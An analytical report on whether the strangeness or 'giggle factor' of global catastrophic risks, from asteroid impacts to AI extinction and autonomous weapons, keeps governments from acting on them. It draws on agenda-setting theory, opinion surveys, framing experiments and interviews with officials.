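# How the perceived strangeness of a risk affects whether governments act on it

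## What counts as a strange risk, and how a risk reaches government

Perceived strangeness is how bizarre, unprecedented or fictional a risk seems to people, whatever its real probability. People who warn of rare disasters often complain that listeners laugh, and that the laughter keeps the subject out of budgets and laws. Asteroid researchers use the term "giggle factor" for this reluctance to discuss or fund work on a risk because it invites laughter. The complaint comes up most often with global catastrophic risks, which threaten serious harm to humanity as a whole. To test whether it is right, we need to know how governments choose what to work on, which political scientists have studied for more than fifty years.

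Governments have treated odd-sounding risks unevenly. In January 2016 NASA turned its existing searches for near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) into a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, led by a Planetary Defense Officer, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016). NASA already had a Planetary Protection Officer, who dealt with contamination between Earth and other worlds, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*. No comparable office seems to exist for the risk that messages broadcast to the stars might attract a hostile civilisation. The researchers who send such messages regulate themselves, and no generally recognised law or treaty stops anyone else from sending them. All three risks have been the subject of films,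 so resemblance to science fiction cannot by itself explain why only the first two have officials.

### Five parts of perceived strangeness

A risk can seem strange in at least five ways, which do not always occur together. The most obvious is lack of precedent. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser who has studied ignored warnings, said in a talk reported by MIT News that officials set a warning aside because the event has never happened before, a reaction he calls "first occurrence syndrome". An unprecedented risk need not resemble science fiction. Clarke told Big Think that when Robert Ford, a former US ambassador to Syria, warned of the rise of the Islamic State, decision-makers in Washington thought he was exaggerating because they had never seen such a thing. People show the same tendency with ordinary hazards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially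 affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) cites a 1962 study of flood plains, where managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit on losses worth worrying about.

A risk can resemble fiction and still have a precedent. When Clarke and his co-author R.P. Eddy asked people about an asteroid destroying a city, people giggled. Clarke told Big Think that this was partly because they had watched Bruce Willis blow up asteroids in the cinema. Yet asteroids have hit Earth many times, though rarely while humans were there to see it.

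Some risks also depend on a mechanism that seems implausible, even to experts. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction of splitting atoms could power a bomb. Enrico Fermi, one of the best physicists of the century, answered "Nuts!", and by Yudkowsky's account thought the possibility too remote to investigate. The mechanism put Fermi off, even though Szilard was a serious physicist and the proposal came from physics.

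Extreme scale is harder to classify because it has two effects, and only the first is strangeness. A claim that everyone might die sounds like hyperbole. Very large numbers also fail to move people who believe them. Yudkowsky reports a study in which researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, and the amount people said they would pay to avoid the risk rose by a factor of four.

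The last part is the low standing of the people who warn. Clarke thinks the person giving the warning matters more than anything else, and that those who turn out to be right are usually recognised experts with data. But standing depends on the audience. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing that the financier Bernie Madoff was running a fraud, and the lawyers there did not follow the mathematics. Financial fraud is a very familiar risk, and the lawyers might have responded differently to the same warning from someone they already trusted.

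The five are worth separating because different things change them. An event can set a precedent for a risk, and a respected scientist can give it standing, but neither changes how many films have used it as a plot.

### The absurdity heuristic

In an online essay, Yudkowsky describes an absurdity heuristic, by which people treat strangeness as a reason for disbelief. A heuristic is a quick mental rule that usually gives a decent answer. With this one, people judge an outcome less probable the less it resembles what they think is typical of a process. Eggs do not unscramble themselves, for example, so a story in which one does is probably false. Psychologists had already described its counterpart, the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge a thing likely because it looks typical.

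Yudkowsky grants that the rule has some basis, since most objects do not fall upward, but argues that it becomes a bias in three circumstances. In the first, someone knows the underlying laws but lets surface appearance overrule them. Physics shows that a helium balloon will rise, for example, so the oddity of a rising object should count for nothing. Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. In the second, more general circumstance, people have other abstract information, such as statistical studies, but do not use it because the conclusion seems absurd. In the third, the surface features of a process change over the period in question, so typicality is no guide. Yudkowsky puts the future in this class, at least over spans of fifty years, while noting that none of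 the twentieth century's surprises violated conservation of energy.

The essay also makes the stronger claim that over the last few centuries the heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than spreading belief evenly over every possibility. Readers objected in the comments, with good reason, because anyone who lists only the absurd-sounding things that came true leaves out the failures. A full list of the predictions made in 1900 would include many that sounded absurd and failed. Another reader defended part of the claim with arithmetic. Suppose a person gives a probability of 1% to every claim that sounds absurd, and one in ten comes true. That person's forecast is ten times worse than a 10% forecast on the claim that comes true, and 1.1 times better on each of the nine that don't. Those nine gains multiply to about 2.4, so the 1% forecast is roughly four times worse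 overall.

Strangeness is probably some evidence against a claim, but it should not be treated as near-proof. An official can reasonably discount an outlandish warning somewhat, but not refuse to look into it at all, and it is hard to know when to look. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander considers relying on other people to challenge lazy dismissals and rejects this as "a coward's way out". That may be fair as advice to an individual, but governments rely on outside challenge all the time, and it works only if somebody is willing to raise the subject.

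### A scale for government action

Policy uptake means how far government has gone on a risk. A six-step uptake scale makes it possible to compare one risk with another:

- **0, no official attention.** The danger of signalling to alien civilisations comes close to this.
- **1, a hearing or speech.** In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew Leigh lectured on risks that could end humanity, and the Australian Treasury (2026) published the text.
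- **2, an official study.** Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, assessed global catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security because a 2022 law required it.
- **3, dedicated money or an office.** The Planetary Defense Coordination Office pays for searches that find near-Earth objects and work out their orbits, as NASA describes.
- **4, a binding rule.** After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled its oil off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a case that DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*.
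- **5, a rule or programme sustained over years.** The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* follows the American asteroid search from the late 1990s, when the target was objects wider than one kilometre, through a later expansion to those above 140 metres.

Each risk is scored at the highest step it currently occupies, so asteroids count as a 5 even though they also have an office. A risk covered by a statute is not always at step 4. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) explains that the 2022 law wrote a definition of "existential risk" (the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction) into US legislation. The law gave duties to officials but put no limit on anyone who might create such a danger. The scale measures only effort, so a government can reach step 5 with a programme that does little good.

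### How problems get onto the agenda

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which a few problems, out of many, get serious attention from officials. The most common account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's account to a 1972 theory of organisations as garbage cans, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move around separately and meet partly by chance.

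Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes a problem stream of issues competing for attention, a policy stream of ideas and solutions that specialists develop inside and outside government, and a political stream that includes party control and the national mood. The streams usually run separately. Change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Someone must still join them, and Kingdon called people who spend their time and money doing so policy entrepreneurs. They often need a sponsor, a person or institution with standing in government that takes up the risk and keeps it on the agenda.

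Timing is the part most relevant to strange risks. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so specialists may need to have one ready before officials show any interest. Many policy windows open, but most close without any action. If no one wants to work on a risk in quiet years, no solution will be ready when its window opens.

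Windows often open because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad. Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that cause harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, that concentrate the harm on a particular place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, but school shootings seldom change the law even though they fill the news. Single events tend not to open windows, and experience of several may have to build up first.

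Under Birkland's definition, a focusing event need only reveal the possibility of harm, so a risk without precedent can have one before the catastrophe that would prove the danger. The Space Review treats the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9's collision with Jupiter in 1994, which hurt nobody, as the focusing event for American asteroid policy.

Risks also reach government through experts. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Officials turn to them under uncertainty, when they need an explanation of how a physical or social process works and can't get it from raw data or guesses about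 rivals' intentions. One of Haas's examples is the threat to "an invisible layer of ozone" seven to fifteen miles up. That description sounds far-fetched, yet governments negotiated over the threat, and Haas credits an expert community with framing the issue and identifying specific policies. But another study in the same issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

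These theories are more useful for organising accounts of past policy changes than for predicting new ones. DeLeo and colleagues concede that scholars who apply Kingdon's framework use the same terms but define them differently. A writer looking for the three streams can also find them in almost any success. The framework is still useful here because it identifies what ridicule would have to damage, namely the supply of people and proposals in the years before a window opens.

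### The causal claim, link by link

According to the argument that strangeness keeps risks from reaching government, raising a risk that sounds absurd damages a person's reputation, so fewer people raise it, and no proposal is ready when a political opportunity to act arises. Any one of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right.

If the first link holds, people should rate some risks as more bizarre than their improbability alone would explain. Describing the same danger in a stranger way, with the same stated odds, should also lower support for acting on it. If people see asteroid strikes only as unlikely, strangeness can't explain a lack of support for acting on them.

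The second link is that raising a strange risk may damage a person's career. If it does, we would expect to find scientists who lost grants or standing after raising one, and officials who avoid certain words in front of superiors. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed a former civil servant who hoped some day to mention existential risk to a general without seeming "a doomsday prepper". Fear of a penalty would be enough to keep people quiet, even if nobody imposed one.

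If the third link holds, we would expect a gap between private and public concern, and many people to speak up once someone of high standing had done so. An experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley suggests how some people's silence can keep others silent. They let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. 75% of those who sat alone left to report it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky applies the result to catastrophic risks, arguing that people look around to see whether anyone else is alarmed while trying to appear calm themselves. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the people in the waiting room weren't risking their careers by reporting the smoke.

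The fourth link is the easiest to check against history, by looking at whether officials had a drafted bill or a costed programme in front of them when an event drew attention to the risk. If they had neither, the case is consistent with the chain. If they had one and rejected it, the silence of earlier years did not cause the failure to act. Ridicule might still have influenced the officials directly, but that is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

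### Rival explanations

Officials may ignore some risks because those risks are very unlikely. This explanation should be considered first, since a government that acted on every conceivable disaster would have no time for anything else. Yudkowsky, who thinks people underrate extinction risks, warns against using psychology to explain why people disagree before showing that they have the facts wrong.

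Governments may instead neglect a risk because no organised group is asking them to act. The Space Review attributes decades of slow progress on asteroids to the lack of a strong coalition: scientists and a few NASA experts and members of Congress cared, but military, commercial and human-spaceflight interests paid little attention. An ordinary risk with no constituency would have fared no better. But ridicule could keep a coalition from forming, so this explanation overlaps with the chain.

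Cost and opposing interests can keep a government from acting on a risk even when nobody finds it strange. A president or chief executive arrives with plans, as Clarke observes, and a warning demands money and attention that those plans need. Some industries pay critics to attack the warning, as tobacco companies did. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, on Clarke and Eddy's research, lists ideology, existing agendas, the size of the problem and its lack of precedent among the stronger reasons why people ignore experts. The first two are ordinary politics. Climate change is a stronger example, because policymakers have long accepted that it is a problem, as Nathan and Hyams note, and still do not act decisively.

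The most developed rival account is Jonathan Wiener's. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener 2016) describes the neglect of rare catastrophes. It contrasts this with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have reason to overuse it, but societies can learn from experience to stop. Wiener gives three main causes for the neglect. People judge danger by the examples they can recall, and they recall none for a rare catastrophe (the unavailability heuristic). Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims (mass numbing). The threat of lawsuits or punishment is also a weak deterrent when a disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for, or might destroy the courts (underdeterrence). This account predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for vivid and familiar dangers. Wiener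 holds that the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for precaution, but also that careless precaution can itself create catastrophic risks.

None of this depends on people finding a risk laughable, which makes the strangeness claim harder to test. Unavailability and mass numbing largely overlap with two of the five parts of strangeness, lack of precedent and extreme scale, so evidence that governments neglect huge, unprecedented risks supports both accounts equally. Evidence about the other three parts could distinguish the two accounts. If Wiener is right and strangeness adds nothing, governments would neglect a sober-sounding rare catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, as much as an equally rare one that sounds like a film. If strangeness matters, they would neglect the one that sounds like a film more.

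### What each kind of evidence can settle

Surveys can measure whether people find a risk bizarre and how likely they think it is, but public opinion is only indirect evidence of what ministries do. Experiments can vary how strange a risk sounds while holding its stated probability fixed, which no historical case allows, but participants have nothing at stake when they answer.

Researchers can question officials directly in interviews, but the samples are small. Nathan and Hyams, for example, spoke to 16 people, whom they found through trusted contacts and referrals. Officials also may not know, or may not admit, that embarrassment swayed them.

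Case histories can establish the order of events, such as whether a proposal existed before the policy window opened, but they are prone to hindsight bias. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people whether a city should have guarded against a flood at a drawbridge. Among people given only the information available beforehand, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions, while 57% of those who knew it had happened called the city negligent. A scientist who was laughed at and later proved right may likewise remember the doubters as sillier than they were.

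Comparing several cases guards against reading too much into one, but there are few to compare and they differ in many ways. Historians also write mostly about risks that somebody eventually took seriously, so cases in which ridicule ended all consideration of a risk are the hardest to find.

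## Surveys and experiments: does the public dismiss strange risks?

In the late 1970s, psychologists began studying how ordinary people judge dangers. Their best-known results are that hazards that seem new and uncontrollable tend to worry people more than familiar ones that kill more. These results suggest that public ridicule is not what keeps governments from acting on strange risks, though elected officials would have little reason to spend money on a danger that voters found laughable.

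### How people rate hazards

Much of this work uses the psychometric method, which the psychologist Paul Slovic of the University of Oregon helped to develop. Researchers give people a list of hazards, such as smoking, floods and nuclear power, and ask them to rate each one on many scales, including how much control people have over it, how well scientists understand it and whether it could kill large numbers at once. They then average the answers to produce a profile of scores for each hazard.

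Many of the scales overlap. A hazard with a high average rating for "uncontrollable", for instance, usually has a high one for "catastrophic" too. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, which treats each average rating as a weighted sum of a few underlying scores plus an error, and estimates the scores and weights that best reproduce the ratings. In the work that Slovic reviewed in *Science* in 1987, two underlying scores accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. Hazards high on "dread" seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. Hazards high on "unknown" seem new, poorly understood, hard to observe and slow to cause harm.

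Dread predicts people's policy views better than the unknown score does. The more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk mostly follow expected deaths per year (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, *The Impact Hazard*, 1993), while lay judgements also depend on trust and context. Although both involve radiation, people see nuclear power as very risky and medical X-rays as fairly safe, partly because they trust doctors more than industry.

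On this evidence, a danger that is unprecedented and could kill everyone should attract more demand for regulation than an ordinary one, the opposite of what the giggle factor implies. But the two scores cover only some of what makes a risk seem strange. The unknown score includes lack of precedent and the dread score includes extreme scale, but neither measures whether a hazard sounds like a film plot or whether the people warning of it seem like cranks. A pesticide, for example, can score high on both without seeming ridiculous. Respondents may also be less inclined to laugh at a hazard on the list because they can see that a researcher thought it worth rating.

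### The asteroid poll

The abstract *Risk to civilization* says the danger of asteroid impacts had gone "almost undiscussed and undebated", even though some members of a 1981 NASA workshop had put the yearly chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000. This is surprising if dread drives concern, because asteroid impacts should then frighten people badly.

Slovic and a colleague surveyed opinion on the hazard of asteroid and comet impacts soon after *Newsweek* ran a cover story about it in November 1992. The 200 respondents were University of Oregon students, with a median age of 20, and each read a seven-page briefing of media articles before answering. About 25% had heard of the hazard before. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, gives this as the share of "the public" who had heard of it, but a sample of students can't support so broad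 a claim. Still, if three-quarters of students at a university had never heard of the danger, ignorance could explain much of the public's silence.

The students rated 24 hazards on 11 scales. They gave asteroid impacts extreme scores for being unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic, but also for being distant in time. Impacts came 14th for risk to the American public, above floods, air travel and bacteria in food, and below earthquakes and hurricanes. The students might have ranked impacts higher, given how uncontrollable and catastrophic they considered them. But they hardly dismissed the risk by ranking it near the middle, especially since most of them had just learned about it.

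Their other answers suggest that most of the doubters were thinking about the odds. The survey quoted scientists as expecting a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, and 56% of the students took this to mean that "we don't really have to worry about this threat in our own lifetimes". That view is defensible, because if such impacts come at random about once in 500,000 years, the chance of one in the next 50 years is 1 in 10,000. Another 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. This is a mistake, because a random event can happen next year, but Morrison and colleagues had met many scientists who made it too. However, a third of the students rejected the scientists' figure as unbelievable. The reason offered to them was that nobody can predict the future for hundreds of thousands of years, so they had apparently mistaken an average rate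 for a forecast.

Morrison and colleagues were mildly surprised by how much credibility the scientists had, but the students were much warier of the proposed remedies. They gave modest support to searching for asteroids, wanted more data before anyone built a defence, and often opposed weapons in space even to deflect an asteroid on its way to Earth. Support for tracking and defence was highest among those who trusted both scientists and the government, and lowest among those who worried about militarising space or thought the next big impact was very far off. Both are ordinary political or practical objections. An official who declined to fund a nuclear interceptor after seeing these results would have been following opinion, so ridicule isn't needed to explain the decision.

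Before the poll, the students read seven pages of articles that presented the hazard as a serious scientific subject. The poll therefore shows that young people take asteroids fairly seriously after a detailed explanation, but not how they would react to a single sentence from a stranger. Chapman, one of the scientists involved, writes that the giggle factor of those years appeared mainly in media commentary and among columnists and humorists.

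### What people tell pollsters about AI and other catastrophes

Agreement with one sentence about AI ranged from about 40% to 93% across three groups surveyed. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the sentence in May 2023, and hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. It called reducing the danger that AI will wipe out humanity "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks on that scale. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov put the sentence to 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. A student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both results alongside its own survey of people who came to a Harvard lecture on the subject, 93% of whom agreed before the lecture began.

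If most people thought the risk was ridiculous, 70% would not have agreed with the statement. But people readily agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and this statement lists extinction by AI alongside two dangers that people already take seriously. The voters were also polled in 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that their answers are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026.

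Agreement is also high when pollsters ask about government planning. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults, weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Two-thirds (66%) supported specific government plans for catastrophic risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Trust in scientists, which was also one of the predictors among the Oregon students, was the strongest predictor of support, while political orientation made no major difference.

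This is good evidence that New Zealanders do not mind their government planning for the end of civilisation. It is weaker evidence about strange risks, because nuclear war and pandemics are among the least strange catastrophic risks. A respondent who supports plans for both might still dismiss a plan for runaway AI.

None of these questions requires people to choose between priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It finds that around 60% of respondents across several polls, including this one, were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. People can sincerely agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority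 and still never vote on it. The paper cites research finding that when the public gives an issue little weight, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. If that is right, whether the public takes a strange risk seriously may matter less than how officials feel about raising it.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. They also suspect that films have led people to associate AI takeover with superhero villains. The test can't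 separate these explanations, because a warning about a child's safety differs from a warning about extinction in nearly every respect. Strangeness may be part of the reason existential risk did worst, but another part may be that parents care more about their children than about a remote possibility.

### Do extinction headlines make people scoff?

Experiments can show more than surveys because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. The largest experimental study on AI tested a different claim, often made by critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and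 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

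Reading extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If people dismissed such headlines as fiction, the ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment showed a rise of 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance). These effects are small, and the capability question was muddled. It asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later decided that it might mix up likelihood with impact.

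The evidence was mixed, but mostly against the idea that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

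Participants thought extinction-type outcomes less likely than present harms, as we would expect if they were judging probability in the ordinary way. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of both about the same. A ten-point scale may leave little room to put extinction above mass unemployment, but the result also closely resembles the mass numbing that Wiener describes, where concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Mass numbing would lead people to neglect AI catastrophe even if they didn't find it silly.

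Like the asteroid briefing, the *New York Times* style gave the warning a respectable source, which matters because participants might have reacted differently to the same claim on a placard. Even researchers in this area don't always treat the subject soberly. Hoes's social media post announcing the paper contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but calls the phrase "totally inappropriate".

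### Killer robots and other names

A direct test of strangeness would describe the same danger soberly to half the participants and in the language of science fiction to the other half, keep the odds and consequences the same, and then ask whether government should act. Weapons that select their own targets almost allow such a test, because they are already known both as "autonomous weapons" and as "killer robots". Campaigners for a ban use the second name, and critics accused them of scaremongering.

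The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in about 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents answered a question in dry military language about handing targeting decisions to machines, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A later question compared a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" with a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of them strongly.

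A reader commented that the label might make a serious issue easy to belittle, rather than frightening people, because it could bring the *Terminator* films to mind. Carpenter replied that the survey was partly meant to test this, and that the label had little effect on public support in either direction. Carpenter thinks the label did help the campaign get media coverage, and that campaigners chose it mainly for that purpose.

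It is a fairly weak test, though. With 500 people in each half of the sample, a difference has to reach about six percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of support. Some people could also have become more worried and others less, offsetting each other in the average. And machines that decide whom to kill may sound like science fiction whatever they are called. If so, both halves were reacting to a strange risk, and the experiment varied only how strange it seemed.

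Fixed opinions don't seem to explain why the name alone had no effect on people's answers. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), another researcher's reply to Carpenter, reports that public support for the weapons rises when a survey presents them as necessary.

Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested whether science fiction shapes these views. They published the experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the order nor the "killer robots" label had a significant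 effect on the sample as a whole.

Heavy viewers of science fiction, by contrast, opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but don't quantify it in their summary. Part of it is only a correlation, since people who seek out films about murderous machines may already have disliked such machines. Still, if resemblance to fiction made people dismiss a danger, those who knew the fiction best and had just been reminded of it should have worried less.

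None of these studies fully tests whether people dismiss a risk because it seems strange. Carpenter's wording test comes closest, but it did not hold a stated probability constant, and it concerned a weapon that governments were already debating. A lurid name might do more to make people dismiss a danger that has no military sponsor and no campaign behind it.

### Bringing a distant risk closer

People may neglect a risk because they cannot picture it happening to them, rather than because it seems absurd. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change this with a system that uses language models to help people write stories about their own lives. A participant answers questions about work, family and daily routine. The system drafts the start of an event that fits those answers, works out how the event might affect that person, and offers short suggestions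 as the participant continues the story. Writing took about six minutes in the first of two experiments.

That experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to grants for training specialists. In the second experiment, which had 894 participants, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The table gives the effects of personalised writing in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

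| Effect of personalised writing | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How close the risk feels, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 is large for a few minutes of writing. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who did the writing scored higher than about 70% of those who read the expert's story. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to show the larger effect on attitudes because the topic is less polarised than science funding. Between the experiments, they also replaced the two attitude questions with seven sliders chosen to give scores more room to move, so better measurement may explain some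 of the difference.

In the science-funding experiment, the system changed policy attitudes among people who knew little about the topic and had almost no effect on the rest. This fits Wiener's point about disasters that nobody can recall: a vivid substitute for the missing memory increases support for preventing them. People don't ridicule satellite security, so the gain can't have come from overcoming ridicule. It is unknown whether six minutes of writing could do the same for a risk that does sound absurd. A personal story about an AI takeover might make the risk seem real, or it might make it seem fictional.

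Kestin and Soares studied a much longer exposure to a much stranger claim. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had about 13 minutes more. Of those attending, 89 chose to answer the same anonymous questions both before and after the event.

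In the main question, participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

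This audience was very different from the public. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. People who find the idea ridiculous don't usually attend such events, so this one could not measure how common that reaction is. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have felt after the talk that a higher answer was expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and Soares, who was measuring the talk's effect, was also the speaker. The newcomers' answers are still informative, because their estimates beforehand were much like everyone else's. After an hour of discussion about human extinction, none of them thought it less likely, which would be odd if people found the idea more absurd as they learned more about it.

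### Private answers and people in office

Respondents gave nearly all of these answers in private, but the giggle factor concerns how people behave around others. A student who rates asteroids above air travel on a questionnaire might still keep quiet in a seminar if others were laughing. High private concern therefore doesn't rule out a strong taboo on speaking. To detect such a taboo, a survey would have to ask people what they think others believe, or whether they would raise the subject at work. Interviews with officials come closer to detecting it than opinion polls do.

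Surveys of people in office are rarer than surveys of voters. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, and received 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

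So officials' views on a new technology can change a lot in a year without any disaster. AI may have seemed less like fiction once people could use it at home, but news coverage and public debate grew at the same time, and Hatz and colleagues can't separate these causes. Most of the harms they report on are familiar, such as surveillance (which 83% expected to increase) and misinformation (69%). The closest to a global catastrophe is war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. Officials who worry about surveillance may still be too embarrassed to bring up extinction.

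Local officials also have little power over national security or AI research, and 57% thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. While 30% felt well enough informed to make such decisions, 52% did not. Officials who think a problem is someone else's job and don't understand it well will probably leave it alone, however seriously voters take it.

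## Interviews: how officials and experts treat risks that sound far-fetched

Officials can tell an interviewer things they would never put in a policy document, such as which words they avoid in front of a general. Few researchers have asked them about catastrophic risks. Nathan and Hyams, at the University of Warwick, did so in late 2019 and 2020. Their 16 interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups. All had roles in governing AI or biotechnology, though some did not work directly on catastrophic risks.

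### What sixteen insiders said

The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about dangers from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements dealt with them, and what prevented better ones. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, revising both as they read. This method shows the range of opinion in a group, but Nathan and Hyams don't report how many people held each view.

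The interviews revealed four themes. Under "scepticism", interviewees doubted that existing policies would work, which is different from doubting the risks. Under "realism", they described how rivalry between states and institutions limits what anyone can do. They still thought individuals could have "influence", often by choosing the right words. Under "governance outside of government", several placed more hope in codes of conduct, research funders and private finance than in the state.

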